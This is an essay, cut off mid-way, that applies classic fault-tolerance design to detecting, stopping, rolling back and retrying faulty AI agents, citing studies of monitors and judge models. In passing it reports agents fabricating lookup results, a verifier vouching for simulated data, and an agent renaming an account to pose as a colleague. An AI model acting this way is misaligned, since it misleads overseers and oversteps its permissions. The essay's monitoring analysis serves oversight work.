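# Fail-fast design, process pairs, checkpoints and rollback for overseeing AI agents

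## What were fail-fast modules, process pairs, checkpoints and transactions designed to do?

Fail-fast design, process pairs, checkpoints and rollback are techniques that keep a computer system working when some of its parts fail. A fail-fast part stops as soon as it detects a fault in itself. A process pair is two copies of a program, a primary that does the work and a backup that takes over if the primary stops. A checkpoint is a saved copy of state from which work can resume. Rollback undoes half-finished changes by returning the state to an earlier checkpoint or to the start of a unit of work. Engineers combined these techniques in the 1970s and 1980s to build computers for customers who needed their machines to keep running. Tandem Computers of Cupertino, California, sold such machines under the name NonStop.

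AI agents pose a related problem. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. It can edit files, change databases and send payments, and it makes mistakes. Techniques designed to survive processor failures might also contain an agent's bad decisions, but that depends on the assumptions behind the original designs.

### Ninety minutes, every two weeks

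In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray, a researcher at Tandem, describes these designs and how well they worked in practice (Gray, 1985). He starts with conventional transaction systems, such as those that recorded bank transfers and orders. Even well-managed ones failed about once every two weeks, and a simple fault could put one out of action for ninety minutes, most of it spent on recovery. An operator needed three minutes to decide on a restart and five more to save the machine's state for later study. The operating system was back after twelve minutes and the database after seventeen. Restarting the network of terminals took until minute seventy, and users needed another twenty minutes to resume their work.

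Gray expresses the damage as availability, the probability that the system is up:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. The conventional system runs for two weeks (336 hours) between failures and takes 1.5 hours to repair, so it is available 336 / (336 + 1.5), or 99.6%, of the time. Gray argues that this isn't good enough, because hospital patients and steel mills can't do without the computer for an hour and a half every two weeks, and outages tend to come when demand is highest.

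Under the formula, availability improves if failures become rarer or if repair becomes so quick that nobody notices it. Tandem relied heavily on quick repair. If a spare part took over within ten seconds, a machine that failed as often as before would be available 99.9992% of the time, and its users would see a short delay instead of an outage.

A bank wants reliability as well as availability. Gray defines availability as doing the right thing on time and reliability as not doing the wrong thing. A cash machine that has shut itself down is unavailable but reliable, and most banks would prefer it to one that stays available but hands out the wrong sum.

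To find out why machines built on these principles still failed, Gray examined the failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months, from more than 2,000 systems. There were 166, or one failure per system every 7.8 years. Gray excluded early faults in new products and failures of unduplicated discs, then sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Mean time between failures |
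|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance 25%, operations 9%, configuration 8%) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software (Tandem's own 21%, customers' applications 4%) | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment (power, communications, facilities) | 14% | 87 years |

A further 3% had no known cause, and the rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and Gray acknowledges that they are incomplete. Customers probably reported only half of all failures, and operators who had crashed the system were less likely than most to report it. But the missing reports mostly concern operators, applications and power cuts, so they give little reason to think hardware was the main cause. Gray estimated that the sample contained about 50,000 hardware faults. Because the hardware was duplicated, fewer than one in a thousand of these interrupted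 service. That left people and programs as the main causes, and the share due to programs later grew. In *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, Gray (1990) attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to system operations.

The designers expected some bugs to remain. Tandem supplied about four million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived reviews and testing. That makes several thousand bugs, yet the system ran for years at a stretch, so something must have kept them from stopping it.

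### Fail-fast modules

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a mistake in a bank program's interest calculation is a fault, which can lie dormant for years. When the faulty line runs and puts a wrong balance into memory, that balance is an error. A failure occurs when a customer receives a wrong statement, though many errors never lead to a failure.

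Fail-fast design is meant to catch an error before it becomes a failure. In Gray's definition, a fail-fast module either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. Programmers achieve this by writing code that routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stops as soon as a check fails instead of trying to fix the problem and continue.

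The modules share no state, so that damage doesn't spread before a faulty module stops. Each module is a process, a running program with its own private data, and it can affect other processes only by sending them messages. John von Neumann had calculated that a machine made of unreliable components would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for a hundred years between failures. Tandem used only two of each component, and Gray credits the separation between modules for the difference. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas a fault in a Tandem system stopped only the module where it occurred.

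Borr's *Robustness to Crash in a Distributed Database* (1984) describes how Tandem applied the fail-fast principle to the process that managed a disc. If this process found an inconsistency in its own data, it halted the entire processor and everything else running on it. This was acceptable because the machine could have up to sixteen processors, and another could take over the work of any that halted. Borr concedes that it might look Draconian on a conventional computer.

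*A NonStop Kernel* (Bartlett, 1981) describes the NonStop operating system's second way of detecting failures, which was meant for parts that failed without signalling. Once a second, every processor sent a short message to every other processor over each of the two buses that connected them. Every two seconds, each processor checked that it had heard from all the others and treated any silent one as down. This method could not detect a processor that computed wrong answers but kept sending messages, so the system had to rely mainly on its internal checks.

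### Process pairs

A system built only from fail-fast modules would rarely do the wrong thing, but it would stop often. Process pairs were designed to solve that problem. In the NonStop system, a disc or an application had two processes that ran in different processors and shared a name. Requests sent to that name went to the primary. If the primary was gone, the message system swapped the two addresses and resent the request to the backup.

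Repeating a request is dangerous when the first attempt may have succeeded. In Bartlett's example, a program asks the disc process to add a record to a file. If the disc process has already added it, a second attempt produces a duplicate-record error even though the record was added correctly. Bartlett's solution is to give the requester and the disc process a counter each, both starting at zero. The requester sends its counter's value with the request. If that value matches the disc process's own counter, the disc process copies the request and the new data to its backup, writes to the disc, saves the result, copies the result to the backup, and moves its counter to one. The requester moves its counter to one when it receives the result. If the requester fails before then, its backup still has the counter at zero and repeats the request. The disc process's counter is at one, so it treats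 the request as old and returns the saved result without accessing the disc. If the disc process fails halfway, its backup either finishes the job from the copied data or waits for the requester to resend the request.

The backup usually runs the same program as the primary, with the same bugs, so a takeover helps against a software fault only if the fault doesn't immediately recur. Gray conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are transient, meaning they depend on a rare coincidence of timing or load and usually disappear when the program tries again. Gray calls these Heisenbugs, and calls faults that return on every retry Bohrbugs.

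Gray lists five ways to build a pair. They differ mainly in what reaches the backup.

In a lockstep pair, two processes execute the same instructions at the same time on separate processors, so neither has to copy anything to the other during the work. If one processor fails, the other continues. This protects well against hardware faults but not against software faults, even transient ones, because both processes encounter the same conditions at the same time and fail in the same way.

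With state checkpointing, the design in Bartlett's example, the primary sends its state changes and replies to the backup before each major event. The backup is a little behind the primary and in slightly different circumstances, so it can survive a Heisenbug as well as a processor failure. Tandem's experience with these pairs was excellent, except that programmers found the checkpoints hard to write because they had to work out, for every event, what the backup would need to know if the primary failed at that moment.

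Automatic checkpointing takes that chore away from the programmer. The operating system saves every message to and from the process, and at takeover it replays them to the backup until the backup reaches the state the primary was in. It periodically copies the primary's whole state to the backup so that it can discard the old messages. Borg (1989) describes a finished system of this type, TARGON/32, built at Nixdorf Computer from a design meant to let any program survive any single hardware failure. Gray objected that the approach seemed to send a great deal of data. It also depends on the same messages in the same order leading to the same state, which is mostly true of ordinary programs.

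Delta checkpointing sends the backup a description of each change, such as "add this record", whereas state checkpointing sends the changed memory itself. Tandem halved its message traffic by switching to delta checkpointing, and cut the number of bytes sent by a factor of three. Because the backup applies each change to its own copy of the data, corruption in the primary's memory is also less likely to spread to the backup's. Delta checkpoints are still hard to program.

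The persistent pair is the simplest kind of process pair and, on its own, the worst. The backup receives only a list of open sessions, which are running exchanges of messages with other processes. When the primary fails, the backup starts with no other record of what the primary was doing. Programmers like this design because it takes very little code and adds little overhead. But the primary may have left the database in an inconsistent state, and the backup has no information about what is wrong or how it happened.

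All these designs need the two processes to fail independently. Borr notes that a repeatable bug in code that both processes must execute would break this assumption, but thought that eliminating such bugs had proved practical at Tandem. The same paper reports that double failures were more common than the hardware figures predicted, because software bugs and operational errors caused most processor failures. So the assumption of independence was already somewhat unreliable in 1984, even with well-tested code and separate machines.

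### Transactions

Persistent pairs also needed transactions, an idea that came from databases. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all do not. For example, a bank transfer subtracts money from one account and adds it to another, and must never do only one of the two. The program marks where the transaction begins and ends. At the end, the transaction commits, which makes its effects permanent and visible to others. Until then, either the program or the system can abort it, which returns everything to how it was at the start.

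Gray gives transactions four properties, known by the initials ACID:

- Atomicity: all of the transaction's actions happen, or none do.
- Consistency: each transaction sees a correct picture of the state, even while other transactions are changing it.
- Integrity: the transaction is a correct transformation of the state.
- Durability: once a transaction commits, its effects survive any later failure.

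In the more familiar version of ACID, the I stands for isolation. That version comes from Haerder and Reuter's 1983 survey, *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, which Gray cites for the term. Isolation means that a transaction's intermediate steps stay hidden from other transactions. Otherwise, another transaction might act on a figure that later disappears, and then the system could not cleanly undo anything.

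Undoing a transaction depends on a log. In the scheme Borr describes, the system changes data as the transaction runs, but it may not write a changed page to disc until the log on disc contains a record of the change. Because the log holds the old values, the system can always restore them.

Combined with a persistent pair, this is how a transfer of $100 from account A to account B survives a fault:

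1. The request arrives as a message. The primary begins a transaction and subtracts $100 from A, and the log keeps A's old balance.
2. The primary detects a fault and stops. A is now $100 short and B has gained nothing.
3. The backup takes over, knowing which sessions are open and nothing else.
4. The transaction mechanism, which keeps its own records, finds that the failed process left a transaction uncommitted. It aborts the transaction, restores A's old balance and cancels any messages the transaction had sent.
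5. The system restarts the transaction from the original request. The backup carries out the whole transfer and commits it.

The backup has no record of the aborted transaction, but it doesn't need one because the abort undid all the transaction's changes. If the primary had stopped just after the commit instead, durability would have preserved the transfer, and the session would have delivered the reply exactly once.

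Gray recommends this combination, and its great attraction was that ordinary programmers could use it. Bartlett had already noted that Tandem's customers were writing server programs in COBOL with no backup process and no checkpoints, leaving recovery to the transaction software. The people who wrote the operating system kernel, some of the device drivers and the transaction mechanism itself still had to do the harder work of building process pairs, because they had no lower-level software to handle recovery for them.

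A transaction protects against work that stops partway, but not against work that finishes with a wrong result. If a program transfers money to the wrong account without detecting the error, the transaction commits and durability preserves the mistake. Haerder and Reuter write that the database has no control beyond the transaction's boundary, and that only a "countertransaction" can remove the effects of a wrong transaction.

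### A refund agent

An AI agent has parts that roughly correspond to Gray's. The language model runs inside a harness, an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. A tool call is one request by the agent to a program or service, such as editing a file or sending a payment. The context, which is the text the model reads before each decision, consists of its instructions, the earlier steps and the results of its tool calls. It is the agent's closest equivalent to a process's private memory.

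Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer who bought a $40 kettle and a $400 coffee machine in one order writes to say that the kettle arrived cracked. The agent should mark the kettle as refunded in the order database, tell a payment service to send $40, and email the customer. Instead, it takes the complaint to be about the coffee machine, marks that as refunded, sends $400, and emails the customer to confirm. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault is whatever in the model or its input led to the misreading. The wrong database entry and the wrong conclusion now in the agent's context are errors, and the $400 payment is the failure.

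Tandem's system stopped the faulty part, had another part take over, restored a good state and undid the unfinished work. Each of these steps works differently in the shop. To stop, the agent or its harness has to detect the mistake, but the usual defensive checks would pass because the coffee machine exists, the price is right and this customer did buy it. To take over, a backup has to read the same complaint and reach a different conclusion. To restore a good state, the harness needs a copy of both the database and the context from before the misreading.

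The database entry is easy to undo because a transaction can roll it back. The payment and the email are external effects, which are changes outside the state that the harness can restore. The shop can hold such actions until something has checked them, which engineers call staging, or offset them with a later action, which is called compensation. Here, compensation would mean asking the customer to return $360.

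## Can an AI agent be made to stop as soon as it goes wrong?

In the refund example, nobody can restore the order database or ask for the money back until a person or program detects that the agent misread the complaint. Tandem's designers could usually rely on the faulty part to signal the fault itself. For an agent, it matters whether a mistake leaves a trace that a program can check, and how many more actions the agent takes before the check runs.

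### Halting before the damage shows

Computer scientists call the ideal version of this behaviour fail-stop. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines a fail-stop processor as one that automatically halts in response to any internal failure, before the failure's effects become visible. A processor that writes a wrong balance to disc and then halts has stopped too late, because another processor may already have read the balance.

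*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three properties that a fail-stop processor needs. It halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see. Other processors can detect that it has halted. Part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable, so another processor can continue the work.

Real processors only approximate this, since enough simultaneous failures could disable any set of error detectors. Schneider's approximation survives up to *k* failures by running the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeping the data on 2*k* + 1 others. With *k* = 1, two processors run the program and three store its data. At each write, the storage processors compare the requests from the two copies of the program. If the requests differ, the storage processors reject the write and signal both copies to halt.

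The comparison works for ordinary programs because two healthy copies produce the same output, but two copies of an agent often don't. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks with every tool working, and two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A harness that halted whenever two copies' end states differed would therefore stop more than a third of these pairs with no fault in the tools.

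Most software relies instead on a method Gray described that uses fewer resources, in which a program routinely checks its own data. The measure of success is detection latency, the time between an error and its detection, and Gray wanted fail-fast software to keep it short. For parts that hang, he suggested a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm unless the part keeps resetting it. Even well-built programs sometimes stop too late. In *How Fail-Stop are Faulty Programs?* (1998), Chandra and Chen injected faults into the Postgres database system on a simulated machine and found that in 7% of cases, Postgres wrote incorrect data to stable storage before it halted.

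### Let it crash

Joe Armstrong and colleagues at Ericsson developed the Erlang language in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, and it made stopping the normal response to trouble. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. Its programmers follow the motto "let it crash", which means that a process should stop when it meets a condition its author didn't plan for, instead of trying to work around it. A separate process, called the supervisor, detects the crash and starts a fresh copy from a known state. If copies keep crashing within a set period, the supervisor also terminates, which passes the problem to the supervisor above it.

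George Candea and Armando Fox took this further in their 2003 paper *Crash-Only Software*. They argued that because a program has to be able to recover from a crash anyway, crashing might as well be the only way to stop it and recovery the only way to start it. To make that safe, the program keeps everything important in dedicated stores outside itself, and each component is designed to handle other components becoming temporarily unavailable.

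Much of this suits a harness, which can keep its records outside the model's context, kill the agent at any moment and start another. But a supervisor restarts a process when it has died or stopped responding, and an agent that has misread a complaint keeps running and responding.

### A wrong belief that passes every check

Here a belief is any claim in the agent's context that the agent acts on. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical wrong belief. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that it wasn't running in a repository.

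Each command in between was valid, so a check on inputs and outputs had nothing to reject. A programmer can write a check that a balance is a number or that an index lies within a table, because the rule is known before the program runs. No such rule determines which of two products a customer's complaint is about. A check for that would have to interpret the complaint, which is the job the shop gave the agent. The agent's later reasoning doesn't expose the mistake either, because it can be consistent with the wrong premise.

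Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, human annotators, working from a language model's draft, marked the error that decided the outcome. The median run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. About 58% of these errors came from misusing information available to the agent, most often by acting on an unverified assumption, and 33% came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

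Kraishan tested whether models catch such errors themselves, using six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel agencies and similar settings. In most trials, one tool call went wrong, returning either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in only 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tried it on only one pair of models. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

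Those faults came from the tools. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that agents made themselves, in 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks. In 38.5% of the runs that went wrong, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. When agents did acknowledge it, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call these self-detection figures directional, because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study and rely on model judges reading the agents' written reasoning.

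Noticing a mistake and repairing it also turned out to be separate abilities, and good feedback from the environment helped agents more than noticing their own mistakes did. Agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed errors they had missed. Agents on computer-use tasks usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

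### Ninety-five failed runs

Even if an agent doesn't raise the alarm, its records may contain evidence that something went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The researchers had a language model, Claude, read each run in full and record where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did about it.

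Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, in the 88 runs for which the study gives this figure. The largest group of errors (42%) were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting the result of a lookup it had never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

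An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of the responses fully removed the bad state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form. Wang and colleagues also found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it would have replayed the fault, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.

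These figures need some caution. The study did not check the model's annotations against a second, human annotator. It did compare them with existing human labels for the decisive step, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, which is only moderate agreement on a somewhat different question. All the tasks ran in sandboxes, closed test environments, and none caused damage outside them. The sample also contains only failures, so it probably leaves out runs in which an agent caught its error and repaired it completely. The finding that no response removed the bad state therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues, who also examined successful runs, found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them.

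One of the failures in Wang and colleagues' data did not involve the agents' beliefs. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the lead agent crashed. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This result comes from a plain text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on the annotator. A fail-fast harness would have reported the crash and stopped. Developers can build one with ordinary programming, without solving any problem about language models.

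### What a harness can check from outside

Detection that doesn't rely on the agent has to run in the harness or in a separate program. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a human. It recommends several layers of checks, with more of them where the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse, or the agent has wide powers such as persistent memory and a free choice of tools. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

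**Schema and permission checks.** A schema check tests the form of a tool call, such as whether the amount is a number. A permission check tests whether the agent may make the call at all. Both take little time or compute and can run before the action takes effect. They also turn a mistake that raises no error into an explicit error, which Kraishan's agents noticed nine times out of ten. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that rules on the task and its scope, fixed at the start, would have addressed the error in 67% of the failed runs, but nobody reran the agents with those rules to test this.

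These checks miss any mistake within the agent's permissions, such as the $400 refund. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints only work for failures that somebody predicted. Simple pattern matching does badly even on dangerous actions such as deleting data. A keyword scan missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues identified. When a permission check wrongly blocks a call, the agent loses a tool that it needs. Kraishan's results give an idea of the effect. Agents reached their usual end state in 39.9% of trials after a message that a tool was unavailable, compared with 63.3% when nothing went wrong.

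**Re-reading the environment.** Before the agent acts on a belief about a file, a record or a web page, the harness can fetch the current state and compare. One command to print the current directory would have exposed the website agent's mistake at step 3. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged this method applicable in 43% of runs. It only works for beliefs about something the harness can look up, and someone has to specify which facts each action depends on. The harness could confirm from the order database that the customer bought a coffee machine, but not which item arrived cracked. False stops occur when the environment has changed for a good reason or is slow to update, for instance when a payment still shows as pending. They usually do little harm because the harness can wait and read again, though every check adds a call.

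**Stall and budget limits.** A harness can stop an agent that repeats itself, makes no progress or exceeds a fixed number of steps or dollars. This is the closest equivalent to Gray's watchdog timer, and the annotator judged that it reached 40% of the failed runs. It would save a lot of pointless work, because 82% of agents in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs kept going after the point from which they never recovered. But a limit takes effect late by design, and the refund agent needs only three actions to do its damage.

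The limit is also hard to set. A rule against identical calls catches very little, because agents usually vary the details when they retry. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after up to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault, but made three identical calls after fewer than 2%. A tight budget of tool calls stops agents that are working normally. Kraishan capped every trial at 15 tool calls, and 23.2% of the trials without an injected fault reached the cap.

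**An independent judge** is a second model that reads the agent's record and decides whether something has gone wrong. It is the only one of these detectors that could notice that the complaint and the refund concern different products. It also had the widest reach in Wang and colleagues' study, at 74%, because so many runs contained evidence that nobody used. But a judge may share the agent's misreading, especially if it runs on a similar model.

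Actual tests of judges are less encouraging than that 74%. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete records of software tasks, 306 failed and 294 correct, and asked whether each contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but also flagged 161 of the correct runs, giving it a precision of 61%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 50 correct runs but missed 68% of the failures. Newer models may do better, but judging a live run is harder because the judge sees only what has happened so far.

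Zhao and colleagues tested that situation by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs and asking whether each run had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time. It caught 18.2% of the doomed runs when given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. The requirements helped most with errors that break a stated rule, where detection rose from 3% to 22%. A judge for the refund agent should therefore see the shop's refund policy and the customer's original message, as well as the agent's account of them.

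The same monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of early portions of successful runs. If the harness repeats the check at every step, even this low error rate can interrupt many healthy runs. If each check had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run of 27 steps would have about a 50% chance of at least one (1 − 0.975²⁷). The true figure is probably lower because checks on the same run aren't independent.

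Some correct alarms are also unnecessary, because the agent would have fixed the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in runs of desktop and web tasks and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The researchers then trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. Its predictions that an error would persist were right about 70% of the time, so if a harness stopped the agent on each of those predictions, about three in ten stops would interrupt a recovery. The researchers didn't test whether stopping the agent improved the results.

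A rule to stop at the first sign of error would be too strict for much of an agent's work. If the agent is drafting a file that it can rewrite, waiting a few steps does little harm, and the agent often corrects the mistake itself. If its next action is a payment, it may notice the mistake only after the money has been sent. Of Partnership on AI's three factors, reversibility is the most useful for deciding where to put a slow or expensive check.

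### Fifteen actions in a minute

An agent that goes wrong keeps working until someone stops it. The number of actions it takes before it is caught is the detection latency divided by the time between actions. An agent that acts every 4 seconds and is caught 60 seconds after going wrong has taken 60 / 4 = 15 actions in that time.

Suppose the refund agent makes the same kind of mistake with every customer, and each refund takes three actions: a database entry, a payment and an email. In fifteen actions, it refunds five customers. If each receives $400 instead of $40, the shop has overpaid by $1,800 and sent five emails confirming the wrong amount.

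A judge's place in the sequence matters more than its speed, though a faster judge helps. If a judge needs 20 seconds and runs alongside the agent, the agent completes five actions before the verdict arrives. Making the agent wait for a verdict before every action prevents unchecked actions, but each action then takes 24 seconds instead of 4. Checking only the payment is a reasonable compromise. A refund then takes 32 seconds instead of 12, and the shop can still correct the database entry if the judge rejects the payment.

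Part of the latency comes from the delay between an error and visible signs of trouble. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, those signs came about ten steps after the decisive error. At 4 seconds a step, a monitor that waits for them is about 40 seconds late even if it reacts instantly. The actions in that gap are also unusually likely to be wrong. On the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one.

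### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent immediately can itself cause harm. If the harness halts the refund agent after it records the refund in the database but before it sends the payment, the database will list a refund that the customer never received. An employee who looks up the order will conclude that the shop has already paid. If the agent had chosen the right product, the stop would have caused the only error.

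Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A stall limit would have ended the wait much sooner, but it would not have restored the account's name.

A stop therefore needs a rollback. When Chandra and Chen used Postgres's transactions to undo the most recent changes made just before each crash, the number of cases where bad data survived fell by a factor of three. As the remaining cases show, undoing recent changes only helps if the error is recent too. An agent's harness has to work out how far back to go, and judges are poor at this. None of Rahman and colleagues' six judges located the first mistake exactly in more than a third of the failed software or computer-use runs.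 *TrajAudit* (2026) presents an automated tool for diagnosing failed coding runs and reports that 81% of the tool's wrong guesses fell after the true error, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. A harness that rolled back to one of those late guesses would restart the agent with the mistake still in place.

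## Does running a failed agent again usually fix the problem?

After a harness stops a failed agent and rolls back its changes, the simplest next step is to run the agent again. Tandem's process pairs worked in much the same way, and their ability to tolerate software faults depended on Gray's conjecture that most such faults are transient.

### One repeatable fault in 132

Gray found it hard to measure how often a retry works and reported only one experiment, on the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing. When one of the spooler's fail-fast processes detected a fault, it stopped and its partner tried the operation again. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as repeatable. In the error logs of several dozen systems, one of 132 software faults was repeatable.

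Gray also cited a study of MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system. About 90% of the software faults in its system code had a recovery routine, and these routines kept the system running in 76% of cases. The system therefore survived roughly 68% of the faults (0.9 × 0.76), well below the spooler's record.

Gray's explanation was that bugs that cause a failure every time are easy to find, so reviews, testing and months of use remove them. If so, the hypothesis holds only for software that has been through all of that.

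Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, tested this on failures of Tandem's operating system from four months of 1991. In 138 of 169 software failures (82%), leaving out five unusual cases, only one processor halted and the rest of the system kept running. But the system survived only 40 of those 138 failures because a retry succeeded. In another 28, the backup never had to repeat the failed work, for example because it was an operator's command that the system didn't resubmit. In 22 more, the fault stopped a processor running a backup, so the primary carried on. Some of those faults existed only because the process-pair code had added complexity. Excluding these two groups lowers the survival rate to 74%.

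In another 17 failures, the backup took over and halted on the same fault. Compared with the 40 successful retries, this suggests that repeating the same work succeeded about 70% of the time, at least where the cause was clear. The 82% figure may be too low, because experienced Tandem engineers thought that customers didn't report about 80% of software failures, and that most of these halted a single processor. If they were right, the true figure could be as high as 96%.

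The figure is much lower in bug reports for open-source programs from around 1999. Of 139 serious bugs in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, 113 (81%) caused a failure whenever a user repeated the same requests. Another 14 depended on a condition that would probably still be there on a retry, such as a full disk. Only 12 (9%) depended on something likely to change by itself, such as the exact timing of two events. This last group made up 14% of the bugs in Apache, 7% in GNOME and 5% in MySQL.

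Part of the gap arises because the Tandem figures count failures, while the open-source figures count each bug once, however many failures it caused. Users may also be less likely to report a crash that they can't reproduce. The open-source figures are also based on a stricter kind of retry, in which the program recovers its whole previous state and repeats every request, whereas Tandem's backups often started from a slightly different state. The programs themselves probably differed too, since Tandem tested its operating system heavily and the open-source developers were adding new code quickly.

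An agent's task is more like a new software release than like Tandem's spooler, because no earlier testing has removed the failures that happen every time. The refund agent, for example, has never been run on this particular complaint before.

### The same agent on the same task

Agents do have one advantage over ordinary programs, which is that a second run from the same starting point usually goes differently. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks among them at random. This adds variation at every step, whereas Tandem's pairs got some variation from accidental differences in timing and memory.

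Variation between runs can be a warning sign. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly gave agents identical requests and compared their tool calls. Where the runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequences varied. Differences in the details of each call, such as the wording of a search, had no clear effect. A harness could therefore run an agent twice and treat a different choice of tools as a reason for doubt, even when the right answer is unknown. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the result is correct, since an agent can make the same mistake twice.

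Researchers test whether retries help by running each task several times and reporting two figures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k as the chance that all k attempts succeed. A large gap between the two means that success depends heavily on chance.

They are often far apart. For the coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three between "at least one of three" and "all three". *ORAgentBench* (2026) gives the counts for one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in the Claude Code harness, on operations research tasks (planning and optimisation problems). Subtracting one count from the other separates the tasks into three groups:

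| Difficulty | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 11 | 14 | 32 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 23 | 41 |
| Hard | 1 | 10 | 23 | 34 |
| Total | 14 | 33 | 60 | 107 |

Retries clearly help with the 33 tasks that the agent solved in one or two of three runs. The agent failed the other 60 in all three runs, although it might solve some of them on a fourth or fifth. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task still fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

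Newer models also vary between runs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild a circuit by experimenting on a chip's pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 28% of the 18 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33%. With guidance about the chip's function, the average gap between a model's two scores on the same task narrowed from 15.4 to 11.0 points for Astra and from 16.0 to 7.1 for Opus.

Retries may help less with a stronger model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models three times each on root cause analysis (working out what made a system fail). The weaker model, Luna, solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not others, compared with only 7–8% for the stronger model, Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was just 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. Sol's improvement therefore came mostly from consistently solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes, and a larger part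 of Sol's remaining failures recurred in every run. This may not hold everywhere, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which gains in capability did not always bring comparable gains in reliability.

### Bad luck and missing understanding

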